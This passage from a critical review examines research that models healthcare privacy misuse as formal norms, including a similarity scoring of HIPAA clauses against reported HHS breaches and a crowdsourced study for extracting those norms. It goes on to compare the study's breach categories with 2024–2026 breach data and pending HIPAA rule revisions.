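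The requirements are quite weak, however. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so Alice would meet the logout requirement even if she logged out a week later, after Don had read the record. The formula for access requires only one possible history in which a physician opens a record. The first specification already allowed access with consent, so it seems to have met this requirement without repair, unless the model gave patients no way to consent.

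Kafalı and colleagues say that any revision the tool suggests satisfies the requirement it is meant to address, but that the tool may fail to find a revision even when one exists. They also assume that stakeholders have already stated their requirements and that these do not conflict, though in a hospital, producing such requirements may take most of the effort.

### Access control and contextual integrity

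Break-glass access control can already waive the need for consent in a disaster, as Kafalı and colleagues acknowledge, but it does not cover what physicians do with the information afterwards.

A closer rival is contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that protecting privacy means keeping flows of personal information appropriate to their context. According to Egelman's *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity*, a norm about such a flow specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass. Barth, Datta and colleagues expressed norms of this kind in formal logic in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), ten years before Revani.

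The theory describes Don's wrongdoing more directly than Nane does, because information about the neighbor reached a nurse who had no part in the neighbor's care. The norms that Kafalı and colleagues use are better for determining who is accountable to whom, so an analyst could sensibly use both.

Kafalı and colleagues object that work on contextual integrity treats norms as hard constraints, which leaves no room for people to break them. This may be a fair criticism of the 2006 paper, but the audit methods that Barth and colleagues published a year later were meant to find who was responsible for a breach, which presupposes that people can break norms.

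### Moving rules between people and software

*Desen* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2019) added patterns for shifting a rule from software to people or from people to software. In its example of "normify", which shifts a rule to people, a hospital lengthens the automatic logout from 15 minutes of inactivity to two hours, and physicians commit to logging out whenever they leave a computer unattended. In its example of "mechanize", which shifts a rule to software, physicians who had to clear the cache on public computers get a plugin that does it for them and are prohibited from removing it.

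The longer timeout would reduce the temptation to share passwords, but it would also give Don up to two hours at Alice's computer. Kafalı and colleagues state in the specification that physicians are assumed to be trustworthy, which at least makes the risk explicit. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that norms cost less than mechanisms but carry more risk. The difference in risk would depend on the hospital, and the method cannot measure it.

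They also return to the disaster and offer two repairs, one based mainly on norms and one on software. The software repair blocks physicians from sharing information unless the patient has consented. As printed, it has no exception for emergencies, so it seems to prevent the sharing with families that the requirements call for.

Desen had a fuller evaluation than its predecessors. Kafalı and colleagues asked 32 graduate students in computer science to write specifications with pen and paper. All learned about norms, and one group also received a guide to the patterns. Students with the guide found 65 percent of the norms in the researchers' model answers, and 67 percent of the norms they wrote were correct. Both figures were 62 percent for the other students, and chance could easily explain the differences. Among students who had known nothing about norms, correctness was 78 percent with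 the guide and 58 percent without. That difference was statistically significant, but there were only about a dozen of these students.

Everyone in the experiment used norms, so it did not compare norms with another approach, such as ordinary misuse cases. Kafalı and colleagues had cited a comparative experiment on misuse case maps, a graphical extension of misuse cases. The maps helped people understand an attack on a bank, but were not significantly better than system diagrams for finding vulnerabilities.

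Kafalı and colleagues also simulated a town of 100 residents with one hospital and occasional epidemics. They compared specifications based on norms, on software and on a mixture, as well as two drawn from the students' answers. The mixture, which used software only to stop physicians from posting patients' information online, averaged 0.19 unauthorized disclosures, compared with 0.97 for norms alone. The software specification had no disclosures, but on average only 28 residents survived, compared with 45 to 49 under the others. (These averages come from the paper's detailed results. Its summary table swaps them with the figures for average health.)

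The software did badly largely because the researchers made it unavailable 10 or 30 percent of the time, with catastrophic results for critically ill patients. The specification that produced the most survivors was written by students who had used the patterns, and it committed physicians to informing families in an emergency. But the researchers had also given critically ill patients a 25 percent chance of a faster recovery if their families knew. None of the differences in survival between pairs of specifications was statistically significant.

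### What remained untested

Kafalı and colleagues left a larger study with practitioners to future work. In the follow-up poster *Toward Normative Threat Models to Prevent Misuse*, they described a card game about attacking and defending systems, which they had yet to test with people.

They did not measure how Nane scales with the number of norms. Nane handles one norm at a time, which keeps each list short but prevents it from detecting conflicts between norms. A physician who opens a record without consent to save a life may therefore appear in the results as a misuser, unless the analyst has already written in the exception. This matters less if the hospital treats the result as a reason to ask for an explanation, as Singh's account of accountability would suggest, but "misuse" is then a misleading name for what the program finds.

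Kafalı and colleagues demonstrated Nane only on a scenario they invented. They warned that real misuse may be too subtle for the method to describe, and proposed classifying actual health care breaches to check this.

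## Measuring HIPAA against reported breaches

In 2017, Kafalı and colleagues turned from invented scenarios to breaches that hospitals, insurers and their contractors had reported to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA. They wanted to know how closely HIPAA's clauses matched what had gone wrong. In their method, Semaver, an analyst writes both the breach and the relevant clause as norms, and a program scores how similar the two are.

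### From a discarded photocopier to a pair of norms

In 2010, somebody disposed of photocopiers without erasing their hard drives, which exposed patients' records. The analyst begins with the norm that this person violated:

`C(HEALTHCARE_WORKER, COVERED_ENTITY, media_disposal, erase_media)`

Under this commitment, a worker who disposes of electronic media is accountable to the covered entity for erasing it. The analyst then looks for the HIPAA clause closest to the incident and writes it as a norm too. Starting from the breaches saves the analyst from formalizing the whole law. Here the closest clause is about disposing of electronic media, and Kafalı and colleagues translated it into exactly the same commitment, so the match is perfect.

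The clause itself, though, requires the covered entity to "implement policies and procedures" for disposing of media, and does not require a worker to erase anything. A hospital with a sound disposal policy arguably complies even if a worker ignores the policy and throws out a full drive. In *Çorba*, Guo, Kafalı and colleagues (2019) translated a neighboring clause more faithfully, as a commitment by the covered entity to HHS to have such policies. If the 2017 modelers had done the same, the subject, object and consequent would all have differed from those of the breach, and HIPAA would have scored far lower.

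### How the program scores a match

The program relies on an ontology, which is a map of concepts and the relations between them. This one has 104 concepts, drawn from the breach reports and arranged as a tree. A physician is a kind of employee, for example, and an employee is a kind of individual. The similarity of two concepts depends on how many links separate them:

`similarity = 1 / (1 + links) × property similarity`

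Concepts can also have properties, such as a worker's employer. For each property that two concepts share, the program counts the links between its two values and again computes 1 / (1 + links). It multiplies the results to get the property similarity. If the concepts share no properties, the property similarity is 0.001.

The similarity of two norms is the average over their four parts. Kafalı and colleagues give an example in which one norm prohibits physicians from sharing health information with a patient's family unless there is an emergency, and the other prohibits healthcare workers from ever sharing it with outsiders:

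| Part | First norm | Second norm | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Physician | Healthcare worker | 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.17 |
| Object | Hospital | Covered entity | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Antecedent | No emergency | Always | 0.001 |
| Consequent | Share with family | Share with outsider | 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.1 |

Physicians and healthcare workers are both kinds of employee, so they are two links apart, which gives 1/3. Their employers, a hospital and a covered entity, are one link apart, which gives 1/2. The two kinds of sharing are four links apart, and the people sharing (a physician and an employee) are one link apart. The four parts average 0.19.

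The example does not quite follow the printed formula. The published diagram shows no properties for hospitals or covered entities, so the formula would multiply their similarity by 0.001 and lower the total to 0.07.

The antecedents score almost nothing because the program gives the minimum to any condition it compares with "always". This seems perverse, since a rule that always applies also applies when there is no emergency. Kafalı and colleagues deal with such cases through a separate relation, in which one norm "covers" another:

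- A commitment covers another if it applies whenever the other does and fulfilling it guarantees what the other requires.
- A prohibition covers another if it applies whenever the other does and forbids everything that the other forbids.
- An authorization covers another if the other applies whenever it does and its consequent entails the other's.

When the clause covers the norm in the breach, the program counts the antecedents and consequents as perfect matches. These make up half the score, and the subjects and objects determine the rest. In one case from 2014, a contractor married to an employee looked at patients' records without authorization and disclosed their contents. The modelers wrote the breach as a violated prohibition on access without consent, and the HIPAA clause as a prohibition on access or disclosure without consent. The clause covers the breach and the parties are the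 same, so Kafalı and colleagues give it a score of 1. Their printed formula is:

`0.5 + (subject similarity + object similarity) / 2`

This gives 1.5 for a perfect match. Dividing by four instead gives 1, so the formula is probably a misprint.

If the norms have different types, such as a commitment and a prohibition, the score is 0.001 however similar their parts are. Policy coverage is the average score over all the breaches.

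### The results for forty breaches

Kafalı and colleagues randomly selected 40 of the 1,577 breaches in the HHS data, in rough proportion to the HHS categories. Two undergraduates independently wrote the norms and then settled their differences by discussion. Kafalı and colleagues do not report how often the two disagreed.

| HHS category | Breaches in the data | Breaches sampled | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
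| Hacking | 191 | 7 | 78% |
| Theft | 642 | 15 | 87% |
| Loss | 129 | 5 | 40% |
| Unauthorized access or disclosure | 338 | 10 | 32% |
| Improper disposal | 58 | 3 | 83% |
| Unclassified | 219 | 0 | – |

Overall coverage was 65 percent. The consequents had the lowest average similarity, at 0.57, and Kafalı and colleagues infer that HIPAA does not fully state what people must do or avoid to prevent breaches.

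High coverage does not mean that HIPAA prevents a kind of breach. Theft had the highest coverage and was also by far the most common kind. Kafalı and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they left the validation of their coverage metric to future work. They say it measures whether policy designers have "considered" an incident, but it's not clear that it does.

### The same breach can score zero or one

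In 2015, an employee emailed a questionnaire to patients without using blind copy, so every recipient could see the others' names. The modelers wrote this as a broken commitment to use blind copy when emailing patients. The clause they chose as the closest, in 45 CFR 164.502(a)(1), permits a covered entity to disclose health information to the individual it concerns. They wrote that clause as an authorization, which is a different type of norm from a commitment, so the score was 0.001.

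This clause is a strange choice because it is an exception to the general prohibition in 164.502(a), which seems to be the rule the employee's email broke. The HHS Office for Civil Rights summarizes that prohibition in its *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* for 2024 as barring regulated entities from using or disclosing protected health information except as the privacy rule permits or requires.

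Changing the clause alone would not raise the score, because a prohibition and a commitment are also different types of norm. But the modelers could just as well have written the breach as a violated prohibition on showing patients' names to other patients. The general prohibition covers this specific one, so the score would be 1 if both norms had the same parties. If the email was one of the ten sampled cases of unauthorized access or disclosure, this change by itself would raise the category's coverage from 32 to 42 percent.

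In the contractor's case, the modelers made the opposite choice. They picked a clause saying that a business associate "may permit" a subcontractor to handle health information only if it obtains satisfactory assurances. Under the group's own guide to legal verbs, "may" indicates an authorization, which would have scored 0.001. The words "only if" imply a prohibition, but on the company that hires the subcontractor. The modelers instead wrote a prohibition on the contractor, with a condition about consent that the quoted clause does not mention. This prohibition scored 1, while the permission in the other case, which they treated as an authorization, scored 0.001.

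The average similarities of the four parts were 0.78 for subjects, 1 for objects, 0.71 for antecedents and 0.57 for consequents. Together these would give a coverage of about 77 percent, but the overall result was 65 percent. The penalty for mismatched types is the most likely explanation for the difference.

The low score for the email is defensible if coverage means specific instructions. A general ban on improper disclosure contains no instruction to use blind copy, so HIPAA may have a gap. But by that standard, the photocopier clause should not get a perfect score, since it does not mention erasing anything.

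### Which breaches count as accidents

Kafalı and colleagues also classified 1,530 of the 1,577 breaches as accidental or malicious misuse, leaving out 47 that had no description. They counted 669 as accidental (44 percent) and 861 as malicious (56 percent), and concluded that regulating how people behave is as important as building secure software.

Their definitions don't fit this count. They define malicious misuses as attacks by outsiders, and accidental ones as human errors or attacks by insiders. They describe theft as an employee taking patients' information and disclosing it to outsiders, which is accidental by that definition, yet they count it as malicious. Counting the 642 thefts as accidental would raise the accidental share to 86 percent. The mistake is probably in the description of theft, because HHS uses the category for stolen equipment and paper, and it is reasonable to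 count a burglary as malicious.

The category of unauthorized access is a more serious problem. Kafalı and colleagues count all of it as accidental, but the HHS Office for Civil Rights includes in this category cases where employees look up the records of co-workers, relatives and friends. Under the paper's classification, Don, the nurse who read a neighbor's record at Alice's computer, would have done so accidentally.

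Kafalı and colleagues write in their abstract that HIPAA's gaps are "significantly larger" for accidental misuses. Going by the category averages, coverage was about 43 percent for the 18 accidental cases in the sample and 84 percent for the 22 malicious ones. However, coverage was 83 percent for the three cases of improper disposal, which are also accidental. They report no statistical test. A difference as large as the overall one might well pass a test, but a test could not correct for the modelers' choices.

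### Asking a crowd to find the norms

Writing norms by hand is slow, so Guo and colleagues tried paying people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Their method, Çorba, replaces the formal notation with ordinary questions. Workers read a breach report and answered what action would have prevented the breach (the norm's consequent), who should have taken it (the subject), in what circumstances (the antecedent), and whom the breach affected (the object). They also answered similar questions about a HIPAA clause.

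The pilot had 38 accepted workers and 38 breach reports, and each worker was assigned five reports. Two of the researchers graded the answers from 0 to 1. Workers with a good record on the site averaged 0.71, slightly better than the "master" workers, for whom Amazon charges more. Answers to questions about circumstances scored lowest, averaging 0.50 for breaches and 0.53 for clauses.

For the final study, Guo and colleagues rewrote the questions, for example by telling workers to begin their answers about circumstances with "when" or "if". They used only workers with a good record and raised the maximum bonus. The average rose to 0.81, and answers about circumstances improved to 0.77 for breaches and 0.74 for clauses.

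Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new questions, but they were also stricter about whose answers they kept in the final study. They rejected 11 of its 46 workers, including those who had not followed instructions, compared with three in the pilot. That leaves 35 workers, although their table lists 42. Dropping careless workers would raise the average even if the questions had stayed the same.

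The researchers compiled 60 norms by hand from the answers. In one reported breach, a pharmacy resident at a Florida hospital lost an unencrypted drive with information about 586 babies. From one worker's answers, Guo and colleagues derived either a commitment by employees to safeguard portable devices or a prohibition on losing them. Both are sensible, but the choice could determine whether a clause scores 0.001 or 1 in Semaver. Other workers' answers led to a commitment by the hospital to its patients to train employees, which makes the hospital accountable instead of the resident.

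Crowd workers also only weakly supported the clauses chosen in the 2017 study. On a scale from 1 to 4, they gave an average rating of 2.7 to the clause that study had identified as most relevant, compared with 2.3 for clauses that Guo and colleagues had picked at random. For some breaches, they preferred a different clause. The workers' limited knowledge of the law may explain this, but the researchers had no legal expertise either and did not ask a lawyer to check the clauses.

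Guo and colleagues then used the graded answers to train a program to find the sentences in a report that contain parts of a norm. It classified 76.6 percent of sentences correctly. A year earlier, *Poster* (Guo, Kafalı and colleagues, 2018) had proposed using such classifiers to recognize whether a sentence contains a norm and, if so, which type. Today's language models are an obvious replacement for both the crowd and the classifiers, but they would still have to classify the loss of the drive as a violation of a commitment or a prohibition, and identify to whom the hospital or the resident should answer.

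### How the breaches have changed

HHS publishes individual reports only for breaches that affect at least 500 people, and the 2017 study used these. The mix has since changed almost completely. This table gives each category's share of the classified breaches. The 2026 column covers the 100 reports that the HHS Office for Civil Rights listed on its public breach portal for June 22 to August 28:

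| Category | 2017 study | Large breaches, 2024 | Large breaches, summer 2026 | Small breaches, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 14% | 81% | 86% | 1% |
| Theft | 47% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Loss | 9% | under 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Unauthorized access or disclosure | 25% | 16% | 13% | 94% |
| Improper disposal | 4% | under 1% | 1% | under 1% |

Under the 2017 study's classification, 17 percent of the large breaches in 2024 would count as accidental, compared with 44 percent in the study's own data. Encryption may explain part of the fall in reported theft and loss, since organizations do not have to report a lost or stolen laptop if they encrypted its contents to the government's standard.

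Organizations reported 74,299 small breaches in 2024, compared with 663 large ones, and nearly all the small ones involved unauthorized access or disclosure. Typical cases were letters and test results sent to the wrong patient, and employees snooping. Singh's norms describe this kind of conduct best. But the small breaches affected about 341,000 people, while a single ransomware attack on a health care clearinghouse affected about 192 million.

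Applying the 2017 category scores to these breaches gives coverage of 71 percent for the large ones and 34 percent for the small ones. An overall figure such as 65 percent therefore depends heavily on which breaches the analyst includes.

Singh's claim that a broken norm usually underlies a breach can hold even though hacking dominates the reported breaches. In its 2024 investigations, the HHS Office for Civil Rights often found that organizations had added multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, only after a breach. HIPAA already required them to assess security risks and reduce them to a reasonable level. But the office closed some investigations after finding no violation, so a breach does not always mean that the reporting organization broke a rule.

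### Changes to HIPAA's rules

In January 2025, HHS proposed a revision of HIPAA's security rule that would make many duties more specific. These would be the first changes to the rule since 2013. Higgins and Hafkey (2026), in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, list stronger requirements for encryption and multi-factor authentication, vulnerability scans every six months, and yearly compliance audits. Organizations would also have to get written confirmation each year that their business associates have certain safeguards in place. HHS had planned to finish the revision in May 2026, but now classifies it as a "long-term action" with a projected date of July 2027.

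A separate revision of the privacy rule is further along. HHS published it on November 19, 2026, and it takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The revision is meant to give patients their records faster and make it easier to share data to coordinate care, Hughes (2026) reports in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*.

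The proposed security rule would supply some, but not all, of the detail that Kafalı and colleagues found missing. It would require passwords to follow "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming a source. The EHR Association, a trade group, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that this leaves organizations to guess what compliance means. (An NPRM is a notice of proposed rulemaking.) An analyst could write the requirement as a hospital's commitment to HHS, but could not tell from a breach report whether the hospital had kept it.
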